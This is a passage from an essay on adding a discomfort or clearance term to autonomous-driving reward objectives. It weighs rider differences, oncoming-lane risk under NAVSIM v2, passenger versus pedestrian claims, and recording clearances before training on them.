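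Riders also differ, so any single penalty will be too weak for some and too strong for others, and one fitted to the average rider would disappoint many. This is a reason to avoid one fixed clearance for everyone more than a reason to leave out a discomfort term, since engineers already use fixed limits for acceleration despite similar differences between people. But because riders differ, engineers can't set the term's weight using data from 19 people at a robotics laboratory.

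The most serious objection is that giving one person more room may endanger someone else. A car that swings wide of a pedestrian can end up facing oncoming traffic. Ren and colleagues tested 49 scenes in which the car had to get round an obstacle with vehicles coming the other way. The original policy succeeded in 20 and the best one in 25. A comfort term that encouraged this manoeuvre would reduce momentary unease but create a real risk of a crash.

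The NAVSIM v2 benchmark already discourages driving in the oncoming lane. By the thresholds that *CodeWAM* lists, a car that travels 2 m in that lane within a second has its score halved, and one that travels 6 m gets zero. In one second, a car covers about 4 m at 15 km/h and more than 8 m at 30 km/h. This penalty is much more sensible than the one for drifting half a metre from the lane centre. A clearance term should leave the oncoming-lane penalty unchanged and let the car slow down instead of crossing over. Slowing down also has drawbacks for the passenger and anyone behind, so the formula has to include delay.

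A good model of perceived risk might make a separate clearance term redundant. A reward containing both would penalize the same unease twice, which is another fault on Knox and colleagues' list. An engineer should try the risk model first and add a clearance term only if passengers still object to passes they rate as safe.

### Whose discomfort counts

Passengers and pedestrians often, but not always, want the same thing. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) reviews studies in which pedestrians felt anxious around fast vehicles, while drivers felt uneasy around children and elderly people. A driver may feel much more uneasy near a child than the child does. A pass that seems generous to the passenger may startle an adult whose back is to the car.

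In 2024, Kabtoul and colleagues proposed a scheme for shared spaces that tests a vehicle in simulated crowds and sets a pass-or-fail criterion for each metric, including the comfort of the people around the vehicle. They demonstrated it on a navigation system they describe as proactive. Judging each metric separately, instead of combining them into a weighted total, means a car can't make up for crowding people by arriving sooner.

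It seems fair to give the pedestrian the stronger claim. The passenger chose to ride, can complain to the operator and gains from the trip, while the pedestrian has not agreed to anything. A car could use the larger of the two clearances, and switch to the pedestrian's when the larger one would bring it to a halt. Both clearances would vary with local habits. Knox and colleagues note that driving culture and values differ between regions, and suggest that ideal driving might need a different reward for each.

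### Measuring before training

The size of the comfort zone is so uncertain that there is a strong case for recording clearances before training on them. A mistake in the objective makes the car drive badly, which is worse than the misleading report that would result from a mistake in a metric.

Researchers in robot navigation already measure discomfort. *SONG* (2026) reports the share of time a robot stays at least 0.5 m from people, separately from collisions and success. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) combines the smallest distance with how often discomfort occurs. For a car, a useful record of each time it passes a person would include the smallest gap between the bodywork and the person, the car's speed, when it began to react, and whether it had room to leave a wider gap. The last item matters because a policy shouldn't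 be penalized for a narrow gap in an alley.

On every term, NAVSIM v2 excuses faults that the human driver also committed, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). If the benchmark had a clearance term, it would therefore excuse a tight squeeze that the human driver also accepted. This allowance is rough because it would also excuse a policy for matching careless human driving, so the developers would need to check how often it applied.

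Passenger ratings are harder to collect. Knox and colleagues doubt that surveys after every ride are practical or unbiased, and suggest looking at whether people use the service again. Repeat use is too coarse a measure to show the effect of one close pass. Asking passengers a short question after a small random sample of passes, including wide ones for comparison, could show that effect.

If the records show that a policy rarely passes people at less than half a metre when it has room, a new objective would fix little. If it often passes that close, and passengers complain even when they don't think anyone was in danger, the developers have a reason to add a discomfort term and the data to set its weight. After that, they should keep the passenger ratings out of training so they can still check whether people are more comfortable or the policy has only learned to score well on the new objective.
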